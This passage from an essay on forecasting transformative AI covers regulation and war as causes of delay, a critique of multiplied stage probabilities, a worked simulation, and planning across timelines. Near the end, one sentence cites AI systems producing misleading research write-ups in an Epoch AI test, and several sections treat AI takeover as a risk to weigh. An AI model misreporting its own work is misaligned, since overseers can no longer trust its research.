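| 15% cap on capabilities research | delay of roughly a year | better models come later, but customers get more chips |
| Data center moratorium | small until 2028, then possibly larger | fewer chips to serve customers |
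| Licensing rules for AI doctors or lawyers | small, through lost revenue | possibly years in those professions |

Adoption can be slow even without new rules. In one scenario in CFG's *The future of AI*, anything beyond simple uses takes years because businesses need to adapt the software, check its security and train their staff.

Whether such delays belong in a forecast depends on the event it predicts. Licensing rules could push back a forecast of actual 20% growth by years, but they would hardly change Cotra's date for transformative AI, which assumes wide adoption. That date would move later only if the rules cut AI companies' revenue enough to reduce investment, which is part of Leicht's argument. The rules might even speed up development for a while by freeing chips that would have served customers.

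Congress may end up treating AI development and deployment separately. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* discusses a bill that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years but leave them free to regulate deployment. If the bill passed, state laws would be more likely to delay deployment than development, though the bill's own safety requirements might slow development too.

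### Giving a policy a probability

"Governments will regulate AI" is too vague to have a useful probability. A forecaster should name a policy and estimate three chances, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold:

chance of delay = chance of adoption in time × chance that enough developers comply × chance that it lasts long enough

A waiting period needs either an act of Congress or a promise by every leading company. As a reader noted in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, no existing US statute mentions compute allocation or caps on AI capabilities, so an agency could lack the power to impose such limits. The law or promise also has to come early enough, since a law passed in 2029 can't delay a system that a company builds in 2028.

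How long a restriction delays AI depends partly on who must comply with it. A county can stop a data center within its borders, but the developer may build in the next county. A research cap has to cover every developer close to the frontier, including any in China.

How much delay each measure causes depends partly on how long it lasts. Many local moratoria run for six to eighteen months, about as long as a data center takes to build, so developers can wait them out. The research cap has to last at least a year to cause most of its estimated delay. Voluntary commitments need no legislation, but a company can drop them as soon as a rival catches up.

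For the 15% cap, a forecaster might give a 10% chance of adoption before the end of 2027, a 60% chance of sufficient compliance and a 60% chance that it lasts a year. The chance of all three is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 4%. The forecasting panel whose estimate Oscar used gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing would delay TED-AI. The two figures are compatible because the panel's question also covered weaker and voluntary measures.

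The chance that a cap is adopted is the hardest of the three to estimate, and a single event could change it. Only a week separated OpenAI's disclosure from the employees' letter. A worse incident could make a cap politically possible within months, and such an incident is more likely if AI is improving quickly. A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance separately for fast and slow progress before combining it with the technical forecast. For adoption by the end of 2027, the estimates might be perhaps 10% if progress is fast and 3% if it is slow.

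## Combining technical limits and disruption in one probability

One common way to combine an estimated technical date with the risk of disruption is to list everything that has to go right, give each item a probability and multiply the probabilities. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) does this in unusual detail, and was written for Open Philanthropy's contest on the chance of AGI by 2043.

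Allyn-Feuer and Sanders read the contest's definition strictly. By 2043, AI would have to do nearly all valuable work, on a large scale, for $25 an hour or less, including the cost of training and robot bodies. They call this milestone transformative AGI.

### The ten steps

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | Progress is promising, but driving and radiology proved harder to automate than experts expected |
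| AI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% | People learn many skills through years of trial and error, which is hard to speed up |
| AI costs less than $25 an hour to run | 16% | Chips are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | Robots still fail at basic tasks, though they are improving |
| Chip and power production grow enough | 46% | This is easy if AI needs 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needs a billion |
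| Regulation does not delay AI too long | 70% | Governments will probably act if AI threatens jobs and national security |
| AI does not itself cause a delay | 90% | An advanced AI might warn people to slow down |
| War does not delay AI too long | 70% | There is a 40% chance of a severe war and a 75% chance that such a war would delay AI past the deadline |
| Pandemics do not delay AI too long | 90% | Natural and engineered pandemics each have a 5% chance of doing so |
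| Depressions do not delay AI too long | 95% | A depression has a 10% chance of happening in 20 years and a 50% chance of delaying AI enough |

Running costs have the lowest probability, which is based on an estimate of the brain's computing power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's figure. They reason that one neuron is about as complex as a network of 1,000 artificial ones, and that neurons compute about 100 times a second even though they fire only about once a second. At 2023 prices, this would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. They expected chips to become only 10 to 100 times more cost-efficient, so to bring the cost down enough, AI would also have to run on a thousandth of the brain's computation or less.

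They doubt that AI will learn quickly because, in some tasks, each attempt depends on the last. An AI cook that adjusts its recipe after every soufflé can't bake a hundred of them in sequence any faster than a person can. If AI had to learn most jobs this way, it might need 20 to 30 years of training after researchers invented the right algorithm.

They considered seven equally likely levels of need for chips and power. The chance of meeting the need falls from 98% at the lowest level to under 1% at the highest, averaging 46%.

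### Separating the two groups

Multiplying the technical steps and the disruptions separately shows where the low result comes from:

technical steps: 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 = 1.1%

avoiding every disruption: 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 38%

both: 0.011 × 0.38 = 0.4%

Someone who accepted the technical estimates but expected peace, no new laws and steady economic growth would still get a probability of only 1.1%. Disruptions such as a conflict over Taiwan or a pandemic therefore change the estimate by less than one percentage point.

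Disruption lowers a forecast by far more percentage points when the forecaster is optimistic about the technology. If the technical steps had a 60% chance of succeeding, the same disruptions would lower the overall probability by 37 points, to 23%. The estimate of disruption has therefore become more important as technical forecasts have become more optimistic, even if the world is no more dangerous than it was in 2023.

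### Whether multiplying so many steps is a mistake

Yudkowsky calls the misuse of this method the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to less than 2% overall. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that by late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures implied at most 25% for the last two stages.

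Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one takes the earlier successes into account. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than he seemed at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be higher. According to Jeff Kaufman's reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky considers failing to make this adjustment the main problem. Kaufman defends breaking an estimate into steps, as businesses routinely do to estimate how many people who see an advertisement will buy the product.

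A second problem is that people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. If ten steps each have a 98% chance, all ten succeed 82% of the time. A cautious forecaster who writes down 90% for each gets 35%. Each error is small, but they all lower the result. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues that the method systematically underestimates this kind of probability, though its author was only about 75% confident of being largely right.

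Critics of the 2043 estimate found several later probabilities that don't seem to fit the earlier ones, including the 30% chance that war causes too long a delay. The fifth step assumes that chip production has expanded enormously, which would probably mean many new factories outside Taiwan. A war over Taiwan would then do less damage than it would have done in 2023, so 30% looks high. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted this criticism and said their figure might depend too much on where companies made chips at the time.

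Regulation raises a similar difficulty. Strict rules would slow research and chip production, so they are less likely in worlds where all the technical steps have succeeded. Suppose there is a 30% chance of strict regulation, and the technology has a 10% chance of being ready by the deadline with regulation and 40% without it. The overall chance is:

0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 31%

Strict regulation occurs in 30% of all worlds but only a tenth of the successful ones (3 ÷ 31). A forecaster who started from 31% and multiplied by 0.7 to allow for regulation would get 22%, which is too low because the 31% already includes the effect of regulation. Starting from 40% gives 28%, which is still slightly too low because it ignores the regulated worlds that succeed anyway.

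Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the general objection. They say their steps are broad enough to cover many routes to the same result, and that they adjusted for success in earlier steps. For example, they assumed a world close to transformative AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's but would also face a higher risk of war. They later explained that the technical steps assume no disruption, and the remaining steps give the chance of avoiding disruption in a world otherwise on course for transformative AGI.

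That definition avoids counting regulation twice, but they don't apply it consistently. Their estimates of war and pandemics cover the whole period from 2023, yet they raise their estimate for war partly because Russia or China might react to an American company nearly achieving AGI. That reaction could only happen in the last few years before the milestone.

Success at one step can also make up for failure at another. Better algorithms reduce both the cost of running AI and the number of chips it needs, and a very capable AI might get useful work out of mediocre robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for some of this by considering a range of computing requirements. But they multiply the probabilities of the steps, which counts any future without cheap, capable robots as a failure.

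### Technical estimates that events have overtaken

The final 0.4% depends more on two technical estimates than on the method. Raising the probabilities for learning speed and running cost to 80% each, and leaving the other eight unchanged, would multiply the result by ten. These two are also among the estimates that later evidence has weakened most.

At $250,000 an hour, Anthropic's entire compute budget of about $40 billion a year would run just 18 human-equivalent AIs around the clock, or about 40 after allowing for the fall in chip prices since 2023. In practice, the same budget pays for new models, a large customer business and AI systems that do much of the company's research. AI that does skilled work therefore needs far less computation than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought the brain performs. Today's models can't do every job, so this doesn't prove that the full milestone would be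 affordable, but it does show that 16% is much too low.

AI has also learned advanced mathematics and programming without decades of experience, by practising on problems that a computer can check. The original doubt still applies to work that can't be checked this way.

The estimate for chips and power now looks too low as well. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 67% chance of supplying 100 gigawatts (GW) for AI if it needed that much. The Electric Power Research Institute expects AI data centers in the United States alone to pass 50 GW by 2030, thirteen years before the deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also doubted that AI would greatly speed up its own development while it was still expensive, because they thought research was limited more by money than by intelligence. METR's tentative finding that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration is evidence against this, though how much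 AI contributed is still disputed.

Suppose a forecaster now gives 95% for algorithms, 80% for learning speed, 80% for running cost and 90% for chips and power. With robots still at 60%, the technical steps multiply to 33%. TED-AI covers only experts' cognitive work, so the forecaster can leave out robots, which raises the result to 55%. These inputs are illustrative, but they show that a reasonable estimate can now be far above 1.1%.

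### How long development is exposed

The 38% chance of avoiding disruption covers about 20 years. If the risk were spread evenly, the annual hazard would be:

1 − 0.377^(1/20) = 4.8%

At that rate, the chance of a serious disruption is 9% over two years, 22% over five, 39% over ten and 62% over twenty. A forecaster who gives the technology a 60% chance of being ready within two years should reduce this only to about 54%. Multiplying by 38%, the chance of avoiding disruption for twenty years, would apply twenty years of risk to two years of development. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders likewise advise readers in a note to reduce the chance of disruption substantially if they expect transformative AGI within five or ten years.

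The hazard is unlikely to be constant, since progress in AI can itself provoke a war or new laws. If it rose from 5% in the first year to 10% in the second and 20% in the third, the chance of a disruption over the three years would be:

1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 32%

A constant 5% would give only 14%. Other risks may fall, for example if better medicine makes natural pandemics less dangerous. A forecaster should therefore estimate how each large risk changes over time before adding them up. An average over 20 years could badly understate the danger in the last few years before the milestone, when rivals and voters have the most reason to act.

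The 4.8% also covers only disruptions long enough to push transformative AGI past the deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected that if the technology arrived in time, it would be ready in the last five years of the period, so a delay of a few years would often be enough to miss the deadline. If the technology were otherwise ready in 2030, the same delay would still end years before the deadline.

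### Delay and prevention

Their estimate depends heavily on the deadline. The same method gives a 41% chance of transformative AGI by 2100. The chance of completing the technical steps is 57%, partly because AI could spend 30 years learning a job and still be ready in time. The chance of avoiding a disruption long enough to push AI past the deadline rises from 38% to 72%, even though there are 57 more years in which a war or depression could happen. Most disruptions delay AI without preventing it, and by 2100 the world would have had decades to recover.

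The simplest way to represent this is to add years to the technical date:

arrival date = technical date + delay

AI misses a deadline only if the delay is longer than the time between the technical date and the deadline. If the technology would be ready in 2030, a war that delays it by four years rules out arrival by 2032 but doesn't affect whether it arrives by 2043.

Some events might also speed AI up. One critic of the 2043 estimate added three: an international race, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive early AGI, and an investment boom. If each had a 5% chance of bringing transformative AGI by 2043, the total probability would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. Even at 1% each, it would be about 3%.

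Five percent seems too high given the original technical estimates, because most of the failures would miss the deadline by much more than the five years a boom might save. But the calculation shows how easily a very low probability can change. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had not assigned these events a separate probability, and they agreed that doing so was reasonable and would give a much higher answer.

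### Simulating the date

A simulation can handle delays of different lengths and risks that depend on progress. Each run has three steps:

1. Draw a technical date from a forecast that assumes no disruption.
2. Go through the years before that date and draw whether a disruption begins in each, with a hazard that depends on how fast AI is improving.
3. If one begins, draw the length of the delay and add it to the technical date.

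After thousands of runs, the share that finish by a given year is the probability of AI arriving by then. The example below starts at the beginning of 2027 and has only four possible worlds, so a reader can check it by hand.

| World | Probability | Technical date | Annual hazard | Chance of disruption before that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30% | end of 2028 | 10% | 19% |
| Medium | 35% | end of 2032 | 6% | 31% |
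| Slow | 20% | end of 2041 | 4% | 46% |
| Very slow | 15% | after 2042 | – | – |

Each world has at most one disruption. The disruption lasts one year with 60% probability (for example, a strict cap on research compute), four years with 30% probability (for example, a war that destroys Taiwan's chip factories), and twelve years with 10% probability. All these inputs are illustrative.

To find the chance of arrival by the end of 2035, start with the medium world. A one-year delay moves its date to 2033, which is still in time, but a longer one makes it miss. Longer delays make up 40% of disruptions, so the medium world misses the deadline with probability 0.31 × 0.4, or 12%. The fast world misses it only after a twelve-year delay, with probability 0.19 × 0.1, or 2%. The total is:

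0.30 × 0.98 + 0.35 × 0.88 = 60%

The next table gives the results for three deadlines and shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2042 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 28% | 60% | 80% |
| No disruptions | 30% | 65% | 85% |
| Every disruption ends development for good | 24% | 48% | 59% |
| Hazard of 5% a year in every world | 29% | 61% | 80% |
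| Hazard of 30% a year in the fast world | 24% | 59% | 80% |
| 30% of disruptions last one year, 30% four years and 40% twelve years | 26% | 55% | 74% |
| Half the fast world's probability moves to the very slow world | 14% | 45% | 65% |

The third row shows the result of multiplying by the chance of avoiding every disruption. This method makes little difference for 2030, because even a short delay often means missing the deadline, but its estimate for 2042 is 21 points too low. The length of disruptions therefore deserves as much study as their frequency, especially in long-range forecasts.

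Making the hazard depend on progress changes these results little. Even tripling it in the fast world lowers the chance of arrival by 2030 only from 28% to 24%, because most of the assumed disruptions are short. It would matter more if fast progress also made disruptions longer, for example by provoking a war instead of a waiting period. The technical forecast matters more, because halving the chance of the fast world halves the probability for 2030 and lowers the other two probabilities by about 15 percentage points.

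A full simulation would allow several disruptions in one run, including ones that begin during a delay. It would also calculate each delay from the loss of chips or money instead of choosing from three fixed lengths. Events that speed AI up would shorten the time to the technical date.

The result still depends on using a technical forecast that leaves out disruption. The AI Futures Project's November forecast excludes only a substantial deliberate slowdown, so its dates may already allow for war or a market crash. Anyone who uses those dates in the first step should check this before adding those risks in the second.

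## Choosing a plan according to what limits the timeline

A legislator deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know when transformative AI would arrive without a new law, and how much later it would arrive with one. A student choosing a degree can't change the date, so the student needs an unconditional forecast, which includes the chance that legislators act. If legislators rely on a late date that already assumes they will regulate, and so decide not to, their decision makes the forecast date too late.

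Sarma and colleagues think officials have made little use of forecasts partly because forecasts rarely show how a decision would affect the outcome. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance does little to help an official judge whether a policy would change that chance. They recommend asking forecasters how the date would move under different investments, strategies or diplomatic choices. The AI Futures Project can now answer some of these questions because it can use its model, which simulates the training of the leading AI system, to test policies that reduce the compute available for that training.

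The forecast should leave out only what the decision controls. War could happen however a legislature votes, so the legislator's two dates should both allow for it.

| Decision | Suitable forecast |
|---|---|
| Whether to pass a law that slows AI | Two dates, with and without the law, both allowing for war and recession |
| Which degree to take, or how to invest savings | Unconditional |
| Whether to build chip factories outside Taiwan | Separate dates with and without a war |
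| When safety tests must be ready | The early part of the forecast that assumes no slowdown |

The last row follows advice from Sarma and colleagues, who want security policies to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Building a testing programme too early does much less harm than facing a dangerous system without one. They think policies on jobs can wait for visible effects in the labour market, but the systems for delivering them need to be built before then, because retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up.

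### Three reasons to expect 2035

Suppose three planners all give 2035 as their median date for TED-AI. The shortage planner expects chips and training data to run short. The war planner thinks TED-AI would be feasible in 2031 but expects a war over Taiwan to delay it by four years. The slowdown planner thinks it would be feasible in 2030 but expects the United States and China to agree to delay it.

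The shortage planner's extra years are fairly ordinary. AI at roughly its present level spreads through the economy, and governments and companies get used to it. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* describes a world like this, in which agents lose track of long tasks and their training depends on hand-made checks that are easy to game. By 2035, other companies may have overtaken today's leaders, and China may be ahead if it has learned to make its own advanced chips.

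How suddenly progress could resume depends on which shortage was holding it back. If it was chips, progress would pick up over several years as factories opened. If it was data, chips would have kept accumulating in the meantime. Even if computing power grew only 1.6-fold a year, the world would have ten times as much after five years, and a new algorithm that learned from a few examples could use all of it at once.

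During the extra years a war would add to the timeline, governments would compete with AI companies for chips, electricity and engineers. The United States would probably lead at first because it would have the largest stock of chips, as well as new plants in Arizona and Texas, but the government might run the leading project. China could lead if its own factories survived. New chips would return only as fast as factories reopened, but each could do much more than before the war because algorithms would have improved. Even at half the usual threefold annual rate, algorithms would be nine times as efficient after four years. Greenblatt expects the change in chip supply to be one of the main ways an invasion would affect AI risk, and finds it hard to tell whether an invasion would make an agreement on AI more or less likely.

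The slowdown planner can look at AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a slowdown but doesn't predict one. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country declares its computing infrastructure, the world stops training new models during negotiations, and training then resumes under rules that require frontier companies to publish their algorithms. Thomas Larsen, who worked on the plan, told Axios that development would take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year (*First look*, 2026).

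*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a scenario in which the economy still grows rapidly during those years, by about 85% in 2032–33. The signatories would stay close in AI progress, since each could see the others' algorithms. But if the agreement failed, progress could resume very suddenly, because countries would have kept building data centers and the scenario's default trajectory goes from TED-AI to superintelligence in only two months. The plan therefore puts China's new data centers in Canada and America's in Mongolia, so that each side would destroy its own chips before the other could seize them.

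The AI Futures Project itself doubts that such an agreement would last. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that individual members give the plan a 3–15% chance of happening and, if it does happen, a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is the same each year, the chance within five years is about 28%. The slowdown planner should therefore prepare for the race to restart early, with more chips than when it stopped.

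A sudden restart would make it much more important who is in the lead. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, points out that if AI compresses centuries of research into months, a six-month lead in AI could become a centuries-long lead in weapons. The same lead matters little if AI only modestly speeds up research.

### What each planner should do now

| | Shortage | War | Slowdown |
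|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Start projects that take five years or more | Favour work that needs few new chips | Develop ways to verify an agreement, and safety tests for a sudden restart |
| Hiring | Train students and junior staff | Hire experienced people now, in several countries | Hire inspectors, chip engineers and negotiators |
| Spending | Spread it over a decade | Spend early on protection, and keep cash for a crash | Spend most before the agreement, with a reserve in case it fails |
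| Chip supply | Expand memory, packaging and power | Build capacity outside Taiwan | Register chips and make them possible to shut down |
| International agreements | Build lasting contacts with Chinese researchers | Work to prevent a blockade and keep data centers off target lists | Settle inspection rules and what happens if a country leaves |

If a chip shortage is limiting the timeline, building more chip factories would bring transformative AI sooner. If a war is delaying it, more factories would shorten the delay. If governments have agreed to slow down, more factories would mean more chips to inspect and a faster race if the agreement failed. A government therefore couldn't tell whether to subsidise the factories if it knew only that its advisers expected transformative AI in 2035.

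The planners also spread their probability differently around the shared median. Suppose the slowdown planner gives a 45% chance that there is no agreement and TED-AI arrives at the end of 2030, a 10% chance that a short agreement delays it to the end of 2035, and a 45% chance that a lasting one delays it to the end of 2040. The median is 2035, but TED-AI has only a 10% chance of arriving then. A team that planned to finish its safety work at the end of 2034 would most likely be four years late or six years early. It would do better to have a rough version ready by 2030 and a longer programme that goes ahead if countries sign an agreement.

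### How much good an effort does on each timeline

Leverage is how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be correct. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a Forethought note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill (January 2026), compares three dates for fully automated AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies develops transformative AI first, and AI then improves very quickly through better software. Few industries apart from software have adopted AI widely, and no binding international agreements exist. The 2035 scenario is much like the shortage planner's. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, AI has long been part of ordinary life, and AI improves more slowly after becoming transformative.

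Taylor and MacAskill separate two ways of doing good:

benefit of preventing an AI takeover = reduction in risk × value of the future without a takeover

benefit of improving that future = increase in its value × chance of avoiding a takeover

People who favour working on short timelines usually argue that the risk is higher and that fewer people are working on it. Both arguments are about how much the work would reduce risk. Taylor and MacAskill also estimate the value of the future, which they measure as the chance of avoiding four failures other than takeover. Each percentage in the table assumes that the world has avoided a takeover and the failures to its left.

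| Date | No extreme concentration of power | No other catastrophe | People with good enough values have influence | No failure of reflection or bargaining | Product (Taylor) | Product (MacAskill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 76% | 97% | 57% | 50% | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 80% | 96% | 65% | 55% | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 75% | 95% | 55% | 40% | 0.16 | 0.043 |

The percentages are Taylor's. The note gives 0.14 as Taylor's product for 2045, but the four figures multiply to 0.157.

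On these estimates, the future is worth about 30% (Taylor) to 50% (MacAskill) more if AI research is automated in 2035 rather than 2027. The main danger on the short timeline is that a few people seize control. Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of a dominant lead in 2027, and a 22% chance of a coup if it has that lead. Taylor gives China a 10% chance of such a lead, and a 50% chance of extreme concentration of power if it has one. The combined risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%. By 2045 the coup risk in the United States is only 7%, but China is much more likely to dominate than in 2027.

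These figures are very rough. Taylor and MacAskill say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first. Their absolute values also differ from each other's by a factor of about four to five, and some of their inputs are guesses they can't fully explain.

The calculation also assumes that a late date suggests improvements are hard to find, which is partly why Taylor and MacAskill expect slower progress after a late milestone. That reasoning applies to the shortage planner, but much less to a world that could have built TED-AI in 2030 and was held back by an agreement. If the agreement then collapsed, the coup risk might be 22%, as in 2027, instead of the 10% that Taylor gives for 2035. Using 22% in Taylor's calculation reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2027 from about 30% to 19%. A lasting agreement could instead increase that advantage by making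 it harder for one country to dominate.

### Why researchers and funders should aim at different dates

If the future is worth 30–50% more on a 2035 timeline than on a 2027 one, a person should focus on the 2027 timeline only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by at least 30–50% more on it. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably could, because they know today's companies and methods and few others could join them in time.

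On a short timeline, funders are limited by a shortage of people, and would find it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively by the end of 2027. With more time, they can start organisations and train researchers, and might later pay for large numbers of AI workers. The effective altruism community, which has paid for much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year, and nine years of that growth would multiply its resources by 2.4 to 7.5. Forethought therefore advises funders who want to prevent a takeover to concentrate on dates near 2035. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, it tentatively suggests 2045, since the world is more likely to have avoided a takeover.

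Choosing a plan requires weighing the leverage a person has on each timeline against that timeline's probability. Leverage is the reduction in risk the person could achieve multiplied by the value of the future. Suppose a researcher and a funder both assign probabilities of 40% to 2027, 40% to 2035 and 20% to 2045, and both value the corresponding futures at 1, 1.4 and 0.8. The researcher could reduce the risk by 2 units on the 2027 timeline, 1 on the 2035 timeline and 0.5 on the 2045 timeline. The funder could reduce it by 0.5, 1 and 1.

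| Date | Probability | Researcher's leverage | Probability × leverage | Funder's leverage | Probability × leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40% | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 2035 | 40% | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| 2045 | 20% | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

The researcher should aim at 2027 and the funder at 2035, even though they agree on how likely each date is. If the chance of 2045 stayed at 20%, the researcher should switch to 2035 once the chance of 2027 fell below a third. These inputs are illustrative. The case for 2027 has also already weakened, because someone who starts in December 2026 has only about a year left, so only work that is nearly ready can still have the higher leverage.

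### When the important decisions happen

Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* (Levin, 2026) argues that planners should ask when people will make the most important decisions about AI, many of which may come after the technology arrives. Levin reports that Greenblatt would place 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. These dates are noticeably later than Greenblatt's forecast for when AI research will be automated.

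Levin applies this to a student who could start a policy job in January 2027 or first take a two-year master's degree. The degree would make the student 40% more effective until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. Levin also assumes that work before 2029 has three times the leverage of work in 2029–2036, and that work after 2036 has a third as much. Multiplying Greenblatt's four percentages by these factors and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The table compares the two choices up to 2036.

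| Method | Start work in 2027 | Take the degree first |
|---|---|---|
| Assume AI arrives at the median date, the end of 2033 | 7 years × 1 = 7 | 5 years × 1.4 = 7 |
| Use the importance of decisions | 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 | (25 + 20) × 1.4 = 63 |
| Use importance and leverage | 44 + 24 + 19 = 87 | (24 + 19) × 1.4 = 60 |

The degree and the alternative come out equal when judged by the median date. The degree is slightly better when judged by the importance of decisions, and a clear mistake when judged by leverage. Levin says the leverage figures may be totally wrong. But the degree becomes the worse choice once work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years, so the student doesn't need to believe it has three times the leverage to decide against the degree.

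### Spreading work across dates

In an essay on "broad timelines", the philosopher Toby Ord makes a more general case for planning across a range of dates. Experts disagree widely, and most also give wide ranges themselves. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. He wants governments to prepare more for an early arrival, when the world would be least ready. He also thinks people already working on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more to pay off, such as founding a research field.

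Ord's own example is writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. The book is still the best choice if it would otherwise do at least 1.25 times as much good as the best quick project. For someone who gives it only a 40% chance of being in time, it would have to do 2.5 times as much good. That threshold is much harder to meet, though some long projects would meet it.

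In reply, Greenblatt agrees that people should have a wide range of dates but thinks most people should focus their work on short timelines, because an early date is likely enough to plan for and work has more leverage if timelines are short. Greenblatt also thinks work aimed at an early date transfers well to later dates, and better than work aimed at a later date transfers to earlier ones.

This seems right for much technical work. A tool that detects misbehaviour in today's agents will probably help with their successors, while a study of the AI of 2045 may concern a design that nobody builds. It is less convincing for work that must happen in sequence. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney agrees that switching from short to long timelines is usually easier than the reverse, but notes that nobody can rush community building at the end. Nesov objects differently in *Short Timelines don't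 Devalue Long Horizon Research*, arguing that even an unfinished research programme could be useful on a short timeline, because early AIs that can do research could take it over. That works only if people can trust the AIs' research, and the misleading write-ups in Epoch AI's test are a reason to doubt that they can.

How well work transfers also depends on the cause of the delay. Preparations for a sprint in 2028 would be useful if an agreement collapsed in 2033, since progress would be sudden in both cases. They would be less useful after a war that had put AI development under military control.

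As a rough compromise, Delaney suggests planning around the 30th percentile, the date by which the forecaster gives a 30% chance of arrival. For the slowdown planner above, that date is 2030, which assumes no agreement, while the median is 2035. Delaney admits that this rule is simplistic and thinks people should specialise even if they agree on the forecast, with staff at frontier AI companies planning for very short timelines and high-school students for longer ones.

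A portfolio therefore makes more sense for a community or a large funder than for one person. In the example above, 22% of the funder's expected benefit comes from 2027, 61% from 2035 and 17% from 2045. Those shares are a reasonable first division of the budget, but the funder should move money away from 2027 once the good projects that can finish in time are fully funded.

### Preparations that don't depend on the date

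*Enough about AI timelines* recommends actions that work on any timeline, such as campaigning for a pause. A pause may be a good idea whatever the date, but its value still depends on what limits AI. If a lack of data would hold AI back until 2035 anyway, a pause in 2028 would gain little time.

The investments that Sarma and colleagues recommend for governments are better candidates. They are technical experts on staff, the ability to test AI systems, a way to track their progress, and regular forums with other countries. All three planners would use these, though for different purposes. For example, the staff who test models for the shortage planner could also check compliance for the slowdown planner.

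Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, warn against preparing only for the likeliest case. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but preparations for it did not anticipate a virus that people could spread without symptoms, as happened with Covid-19. Mengesha and colleagues instead list varied crises and ask which government abilities would help in each. In their pilot, the ability to mobilise institutions and the ability to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule. An exception was the rule that counted only abilities that could stop a crisis outright, which favoured containing AI systems already in use. The ranking is weak evidence because the pilot covered only 13 of 65 abilities, with at most two ratings for each.

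### A plan with triggers

A trigger is an observable event that makes a planner reconsider. Mengesha and colleagues describe "if-then commitments", in which AI developers decide in advance which measures they will take if a model shows a dangerous ability. Nobody has to predict when that will happen, but people can argue about where the threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, until it is too late to act.

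Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic tripwires for a similar reason. AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy much. A better trigger would start a review with a fixed deadline, run by a named person, with the first steps prepared in advance and easy to reverse. In the table, the thresholds for AI research come from Sarma and colleagues, and the others are illustrative.

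| Limit | Sign to watch | Threshold | Change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Leading developers' compute and AI time horizons | Compute grows less than 2.5-fold in a year and horizons take over ten months to double | Shift money towards training researchers, and reassess who will lead |
| Data | Secret tests of unfamiliar jobs | One system learns most of the jobs from a few dozen examples | Bring the date forward at once, because the chips already exist |
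| Research progress | AI's share of the work | AI completes software projects of several weeks alone, or automates over half of AI research | Review every project that needs a late date to pay off |
| Investment | Large technology companies' capital spending | Falls by a quarter within six months | Add the estimated delay, and use reserves to keep research teams together |
| War | Taiwan's chip exports | Down by half for a month | Add the estimated delay, and favour work that needs no new chips |
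| Agreed slowdown | Inspections in the United States and China | Inspectors have had full access for six months | Start more five-year projects, but keep the emergency plan |
| Failed agreement | The same inspections | Either country refuses access for two weeks | Return to the short-timeline plan immediately |

The compute threshold follows from the model by Whitfill and colleagues. If fourfold growth in compute doubles time horizons every seven months, 2.5-fold growth should double them about every ten and a half months. If compute growth slowed but time horizons kept doubling at the same rate, AI labour would be compensating for the slower growth in compute, and the planner should keep the early date. An earlier sign of a compute slowdown would be investors waiting for revenue from one generation of clusters before they pay for the next, as Epoch AI expects in *Compute scaling will slow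 down due to increasing lead times*.

The investment trigger matters especially to funders with wealth in AI shares, where much of the AI safety community's wealth is held. A crash would delay AI, making longer projects more useful, but it would also cut these funders' budgets. To fund those projects, they would need to sell some shares before the crash.

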